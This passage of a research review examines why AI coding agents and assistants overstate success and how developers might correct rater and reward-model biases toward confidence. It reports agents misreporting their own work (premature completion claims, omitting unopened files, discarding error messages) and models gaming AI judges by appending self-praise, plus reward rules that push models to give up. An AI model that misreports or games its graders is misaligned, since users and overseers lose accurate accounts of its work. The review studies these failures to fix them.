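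Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. In 20,574 real coding sessions, they identified 16,118 cases in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its actions. In 22.6% of these cases, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems became less frequent overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. When Tang and colleagues separately analysed agents built into code editors and those run from a command line, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. Part of it may therefore reflect the growing use of command-line agents, which misreported more often.

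Errors in agents' final reports mostly overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the job was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Random mistakes would probably have led some agents to report failure after succeeding. The pattern is consistent with both an incentive to claim success and a general tendency to assume that a plan worked.

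### What might have taught agents to overclaim

AI companies now look for this behaviour themselves. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards (safety reports published alongside a model) for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on its helpers' claims to users without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also reports that models overclaim, and that they cheat more on its hardest tasks. The cheating result fits the prediction that the incentive to overclaim grows as tasks get harder, though cheating covers more than false reports.

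None of this shows that preference ratings cause overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. Raters or automatic graders may have rewarded convincing summaries without verifying the work, so that a report admitting a gap scored below one claiming completion. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough that agents always did what they reported. Training would then have included no false claims to penalize, and agents would overclaim only when a longer job required more effort. In that case, agents could learn to overclaim even if raters checked every summary.

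OpenAI's account of an earlier model, o3, supports the explanation based on rewards. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. If this account is right, rewards affect how honestly models report their work, though the graders may not have been people. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of their incomplete reviews. The earlier training may not have carried over to long file reviews, or later training may have worked against it.

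Yang and colleagues describe at least two cases in which AI judges rewarded assurances of success. In training, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions, learned to add statements of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. The SALMON project's assistant learned to append evaluations calling its own answers helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. It is unknown whether human raters would have rewarded these statements too.

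*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) comes closest to testing the closing message itself, and it also used AI judges. It studied agents in tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which a program checks whether the agent really changed the booking or issued the refund. Agents claimed success in just under half of their failures on the airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The models weren't being trained during the test, so this drop can't be a learned response to more checking. A customer whose phone still doesn't work probably says so before the agent can end the conversation. Advani also warns that the telecom tasks differ in other ways.

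Advani then asked five AI judges to tell real successes from false ones. No judge scored above 0.65 in any condition, and guessing at random would score 0.5. Removing the agent's final message slightly improved the scores of four of the five judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 0.58 to 0.64. The test had only 295 conversations, so differences this small could easily be noise.

In a smaller test, a model rewrote the final messages of agents that had admitted failure, turning them into confident reports of success. It left the record of the agents' actions unchanged, so judges could still see that the work had not been done. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%). However, the rewriting changed the messages' content as well as their tone, because it replaced admissions of failure with false claims. A judge may reasonably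 treat such an admission as evidence, and removing it could change the verdict even if the judge doesn't care about confidence.

No published experiment appears to have tested how the closing summary alone affects human raters' choices. Such an experiment would keep the agent's work and the rest of the answer the same, change only the last paragraph, and have people choose between the versions. Showing some raters the full record of the work and others only the summary would separate a preference for claims of success from an inability to check them. For now, the evidence linking raters' preference for confidence to agents' overclaims consists of Wen and colleagues' finding that training against poorly informed judges can make errors more convincing, and the behaviour of AI judges.

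## Ways to correct the bias, and their costs

Developers can try to correct the bias when people rate answers, when the reward model learns from those ratings, when the assistant trains for reward, or when an agent reports its work. Most corrections reduce the penalty for expressing doubt, so they can also produce too much of it. An assistant that hedges every answer is as unhelpful as one that hedges none, because readers can't tell which answers to check. Over-hedging is easy to cause. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound uncertain, nearly a quarter of the answers became refusals.

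### Asking about facts before preferences

The easiest fix is to have raters check each answer for errors before they choose between answers. Hosking and colleagues' checklist made overall scores track the errors more closely, but raters who used it still marked factual errors in answers that were merely off topic. The researchers suggest precise instructions, several worked examples and a trained group of knowledgeable annotators, though they expect these measures to help only partly because some ambiguity always remains. Expertise isn't enough either, since programmers in one study missed 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers.

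Raters also need the fact check to follow explicit guidance on hedges, because without it they can't tell which hedges are justified. Guidance that only tells them to reward humility encourages the over-hedging that Ouyang and colleagues saw in InstructGPT. A better instruction would have raters check the facts first and then apply the informed judge's ranking, which puts direct answers above hedged ones if the answers are right and below them if they are wrong. The developer must also use the results of the fact check in training, which OpenAI didn't do with its contractors' error marks for InstructGPT.

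Hiring more raters per answer doesn't help when most of them would miss the error, because a majority vote then catches even fewer errors than a single rater would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that quality checks based on agreement don't remove a bias that many raters share. They focus on how stressful work affects raters' judgement, and they propose a way to test this but report no data. Their argument applies equally to a shared trust in confident text. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the majority may lose the ones who looked the fact up.

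### Help from an AI fact-checker

Raters could check more facts if an AI system did some of the searching. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which carefully selected raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. The researchers hired 475 people through Prolific to judge the sentences using online research.

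They also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a rating. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common rating, and used the share of valid runs that gave that rating as its confidence.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
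| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of those, compared with 71.3% for people, so giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy. Showing people the AI's search results and quotations added two more points, equivalent to about 38 more correct ratings among the 280 sentences.

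The form of help made a large difference. When the researchers also showed people the AI's verdict, explanation or confidence, people relied on the AI too much. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as raters improved with practice, this evidence alone stopped helping, and help that included the AI's opinions made their judgments worse. Professional annotators get far more practice than people in a short experiment, so a developer would have to keep testing whether the help still works.

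*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared search passages with ChatGPT explanations as aids for human fact-checkers, and found that people relied too heavily on explanations that were convincing but wrong. According to Jain and colleagues' review, explanations that argue both for and against a claim reduce this over-reliance, but they also lead people to reject correct help more often.

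*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 low-confidence items. Seeing the AI's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Another group answered smaller questions that made up the task, without seeing the AI's answers. This avoided the uneven effect of showing the candidates, but on the items the AI got right, the group scored 25.1 points below people who saw the candidates, or about eight points below people who had no help.

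Checking sentences is also slow. Jain and colleagues' raters judged about 25 sentences an hour, and the researchers used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. At that rate, a 20-sentence answer takes more than four hours of paid work. Rating only the 15% of sentences that the AI was unsure of would take about 40 minutes, still far longer than the few minutes Hosking and colleagues paid for. None of these studies fed the improved ratings into a reward model, so the effect of those ratings on an assistant's tone is unknown.

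### Teaching a reward model when confidence is justified

A developer with a biased reward model can correct it instead of collecting new ratings. Leng and colleagues designed two such corrections for reward models that favor high confidence scores.

The first retrains the reward model. For each pair in a preference dataset, the researchers made two copies of the chosen answer $y_c$, one with a random high confidence score $h$ and one with a random low score $l$. They did the same with the rejected answer $y_r$. They then fine-tuned the reward model $R$ to minimise

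$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)+\ln\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The first term rewards high confidence on chosen answers, and the second rewards low confidence on rejected ones. Suppose the model scores the high-confidence copy one point higher in both cases. The two penalties are 0.31 and 1.31, for a total of 1.63. If the model learns to score the low-confidence copy of the rejected answer one point higher instead, the total falls to 0.63.

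The second correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. The assistant gives an answer and a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1. The training program removes the confidence from the text, so that it can't bias the reward model, and scores the answer alone to get $\hat r$. It then computes

$$r=\hat r+w(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5),\qquad w=2$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards. Each new batch of answers makes up 10% of the average and the previous average makes up the rest. For an answer one point above average with a confidence of 0.9, the adjustment is $2\times1\times0.4=+0.8$. For an answer one point below average, it is $-0.8$. The table gives the adjusted rewards if the average is zero.

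| Score of the answer alone | Confidence 0.1 | Confidence 0.5 | Confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point above average | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| One point below average | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Both methods reduced calibration error. When Llama 3 wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, the second method reduced the error from 0.26 under ordinary RLHF to 0.15 and raised accuracy from 74% to 76%. The first method's error was 6.4 percentage points lower than after training on the same prompts with the uncorrected reward model. Scores on two tests of general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary RLHF. However, when training prompts asked for a confidence score and the reward model was uncorrected, Llama 3 did worse on both tests. The researchers attribute this to repeating the same instruction in many prompts.

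Neither method uses any information about which answers are true. The scores come from ratings, so if the reward model scores "It's Sydney" above average, the second method gives a bonus for saying it with 90% confidence. Comparing scores with a running average is also a problem, because preference data determine only the score differences between answers to the same question. An answer can therefore score above average because of its question rather than its quality.

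The adjustment also favours extreme confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below. The expected adjustment is

$$2\,(0.6-0.4)(s-0.5)=0.4\,(s-0.5)$$

which is largest at $s=1$. The assistant therefore does best by claiming certainty, when an honest answer would claim 60%.

A method can lower calibration error without making confidence more informative. On common-sense questions answered directly, the second method cut Llama 3's error from 0.17 to 0.05, but the model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a score that stayed at 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A model that gave 77% confidence for every answer and was right 77% of the time would have no calibration error, yet its confidence would never help a reader decide which answers to check. Much of the improvement in calibration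 seems to come from lowering confidence in general, which over-hedging also does.

### Removing hedging from a reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues removed most of the hedging penalty from their five reward models without retraining them. They ran hedged and direct versions of the same answers through a reward model and recorded its internal activations just before it produced a score. Averaging the activations for each version and subtracting one average from the other gives a direction that represents hedging. The researchers scaled it to length one, which gives a vector $p$, and removed that component from the activations $h$ of any new answer:

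$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $h=(3,4)$, and hedging corresponds to the first, so $p=(1,0)$. With $\alpha=1$, the result is $(0,4)$, which removes the hedging signal along that direction. With $\alpha=0.5$, half the signal remains. With $\alpha=1.5$, the result is $(-1.5,4)$, which reverses the signal.

After full removal, every model preferred the direct version of an answer on questions it had ranked correctly and the hedged version on questions it had ranked incorrectly. An informed judge would do much the same, although the reward model is limited by its own knowledge.

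The researchers applied the same procedure to the words "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, with a separate direction for each. They then repeated their test of how well a reward model's preferred label tracks its own accuracy. The table shows the correlations.

| Reward model | No removal | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion (Qwen) | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
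| Skywork, 0.6 billion (Qwen) | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI, 8 billion (Llama) | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork, 8 billion (Llama) | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

For the larger Qwen-based model, the correlation doubled at full removal and disappeared when the researchers went further. Full removal already hurt the two Llama-based models, whose confidence labels had been more informative. Removing the direction discards the bias along with any knowledge the model stores there. Developers therefore need questions with known answers to find the right strength for each model, and can't copy the setting from another.

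Removing the hedging direction left average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, unchanged at 70.1%. To see whether the removal carried over to new kinds of text, Fein and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed in cases where the original and corrected models disagreed. The answers that the corrected models preferred expressed more uncertainty. This confirms that the removal has an effect beyond the questions used to design it, but it doesn't show that the additional uncertainty was justified. The researchers didn't train an assistant with the corrected models.

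### Adding pairs that contradict the bias

Another way to correct a reward model is to fine-tune it on examples where the answer with the favoured feature is marked as worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues added such examples to the preference data, using pairs of answers that differed in one surface feature, such as length or jargon. After the models were fine-tuned on these pairs, their choices differed from the human majority's on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often people and models chose the version with the exaggerated feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and performance on a general test held steady.

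The method would need a change to correct a bias towards confidence. A developer who always marked the more confident answer as the loser would teach the reward model to prefer hedges everywhere. Instead, the direct version should win when the answer is correct, and the hedged version when it is wrong. Leng and colleagues' retraining has this structure, but it treats the raters' chosen answer as correct and the rejected one as wrong. Pairs made from questions with known answers would avoid that assumption, but they would cover only those kinds of question.

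### Rewarding honest probabilities

For some questions, developers can also score answers against the truth instead of relying on ratings. Grading on accuracy alone gives the assistant no reason to admit doubt. A proper scoring rule gives it one, because the assistant then scores best on average by stating the probability it really assigns.

The most common one, the Brier score, penalises the squared distance between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the assistant earns one point for a correct answer, minus this penalty. If its chance of being right is $p$, it earns on average

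$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right]-(1-p)\,c^2=2pc-c^2$$

The expected score is largest when the claimed confidence $c$ equals the chance $p$ of being right, where it is $p^2$. Claiming any other confidence lowers it by $(c-p)^2$, so an assistant that is right 70% of the time loses 0.04 points on average by claiming either 90% or 50%. Unlike most repairs aimed at ratings and reward models, this rule penalises over-hedging as heavily as overclaiming. A higher chance of being right always raises the expected score, so the assistant also has a reason to answer as well as it can.

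The rule is closely related to the one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which sets a confidence threshold $t$ for answering by deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a grader draws the threshold at random with probability density proportional to $1-t$, so that low thresholds are more likely, the average reward equals the formula above. The assistant doesn't need to be told the threshold in advance and only has to estimate its own chance of being right.

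Small changes to the formula can make giving up the better strategy for the assistant. If the developer uses the Brier penalty without the point for a correct answer, an honest 50% guess earns −0.25 on average, while giving up with a deliberately wrong answer and zero confidence earns 0. If the developer keeps the point but doubles the penalty, the average reward becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when the chance of being right is below 50%, so giving up is better only on those questions.

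Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether this problem occurs in models. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on questions about several source texts, two of which they removed at random. The questions were harder when the answer depended on a missing source. The table shows accuracy after training. The logarithmic rule in the fourth row gives one point for a correct answer but penalises confident errors more severely, so a model scores better on average by giving up when its chance of being right is below 65%.

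| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point if correct | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| One point minus the Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| One point minus twice the penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| One point with a logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The losses were largest where the mathematics predicts they would be. Some trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence on questions they might have got right. These answers were perfectly calibrated but useless, an extreme case of over-hedging.

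With the single Brier penalty, the model kept nearly all its accuracy on these questions. Its confidence was also well calibrated on a set of mathematics problems, where the model rewarded only for correct answers was overconfident. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the single penalty lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. A different rule should in theory also never reward giving up, but it lowered accuracy on the easiest of those harder problems from 53% to 33%.

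Tan and colleagues also describe rules that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse. Models trained with them generally leaned toward the error that was penalised less. A developer could penalise overconfidence more heavily for medical questions, but would have to decide how much unnecessary hedging to accept for each error prevented.

Their models had two to four billion parameters, and a program could mark the answer to every question, which isn't true of most requests to an assistant. The rules also train a numerical confidence, which the assistant must still turn into words that people understand, and fewer than half of Marvin's players relied on "I think it's". These experiments didn't test whether a model that learns to give well-calibrated confidence on mathematics problems will also hedge sensibly in ordinary conversation.

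### When fixing one bias strengthens another

Several biases usually act on an assistant at once, and correcting one can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a correction for overly long answers. They trained the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to score well with the Llama-based Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in the answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths.

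| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right and wrong answers by confidence (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the assistant more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy and its tendency to give in to users barely changed. The runs without a penalty stayed at the original model's levels of confidence and accuracy, so the researchers attribute the damage to the penalty rather than to RLHF in general.

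Hedges add length, so a length penalty discourages them. At the strongest setting, the penalty was 0.08 points of reward per token, so a ten-token hedge reduced the reward by 0.8 points, about twice the gap implied by a 60% preference for assertive answers. With a penalty that large, an assistant would learn to drop hedges even if the reward model had no bias against them. However, the experiment measured stated confidence, not the number of hedges, and it doesn't show exactly how the penalty affected the answers.

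Developers would probably not have noticed this failure in the usual tests of reward models, which score a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because the outcome also depends on the assistant. Suppose one assistant hedges its short and long answers equally often, while another hedges only its long ones. A length penalty shifts both towards short answers, but only the second then hedges less often. The reward model scores the same on the fixed test in both cases.

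They also surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. In their own tests, they used corrected versions of Fein and colleagues' five reward models to pick the highest-scoring of many answers. One published correction for length cut the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers on one set of prompts, three of them more strongly than they had favoured either longer or shorter ones before.

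Fein and colleagues' removal of the length direction did better but lowered quality for one of the five models, according to the newer study, which shares two lead authors with theirs. Nobody has run the same check on their removal of hedging. An assistant trained with a model corrected for hedging might hedge everything, or become more long-winded, since hedged answers are longer.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers test a corrected reward model by using it to choose answers or briefly train an assistant, starting from at least two different models. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and agreement with users, along with correctness. When the correction targets confidence bias, it would make sense to count hedges separately on right and wrong answers, because a rise on both would be over-hedging. This testing takes more work than running a fixed benchmark,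 and it can only detect the side effects that developers measure.

### Checking a closing summary against the work

An agent's closing summary offers a way to check claims that most answers lack, because a record of the work usually exists. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker suggests a procedure, with the agent's log taking the place of the web. A program would split the summary into claims, find the lines in the log that bear on each one, and show them to the rater. For the overstated report on the OpenCode plugin, the result might look like this:

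| Claim in the summary | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I rebuilt the plugin" | Changes to the plugin's files | Supported |
| "it initializes in 19 ms" | A test with a mock client | Supported only in isolation |
| "it will now start normally in OpenCode" | No run inside OpenCode | Unsupported |

Jain and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on a program's verdicts and explanations, which suggests showing raters the log lines without the verdict. Yang and colleagues compared reports with records in a similar way in their study of coding agents, but no published experiment appears to have given such comparisons to annotators or trained an agent on the outcome.

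A comparison of this kind could make honest reporting a better strategy than overclaiming. In the main example of the earlier model, this required raters to catch 20% of overclaims. A program that checked every summary and caught only half of the overclaims would easily exceed that threshold, without anybody reading the whole log.

The record can be misleading too. An agent that discards error messages, as in the example from Lang and colleagues, leaves a log that supports its report. A developer can reduce this risk by having a separate program record what happened, so that the agent can't edit the log. But even a complete and accurate log may not show whether the agent's report is correct, as with the agent whose work passed its tests but ended up in the wrong place.

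Checking claims one by one also misses omissions. Grok 4.6, for example, usually didn't mention the files it hadn't opened. To catch omissions, the program would also have to list what the user's request required and check whether the summary accounts for each part. For a review of 100 files, that means comparing the files opened with the files requested, as Smyth and colleagues did.

The same list would guard against the over-hedged report on the plugin, which is too vague for a log to contradict. If the rating also depends on whether the summary reports the 19-millisecond test and the missing run in OpenCode, the faithful report scores higher than the vague one. A developer would also need to watch the length of the summaries to avoid the overjustification that Lang and colleagues described.
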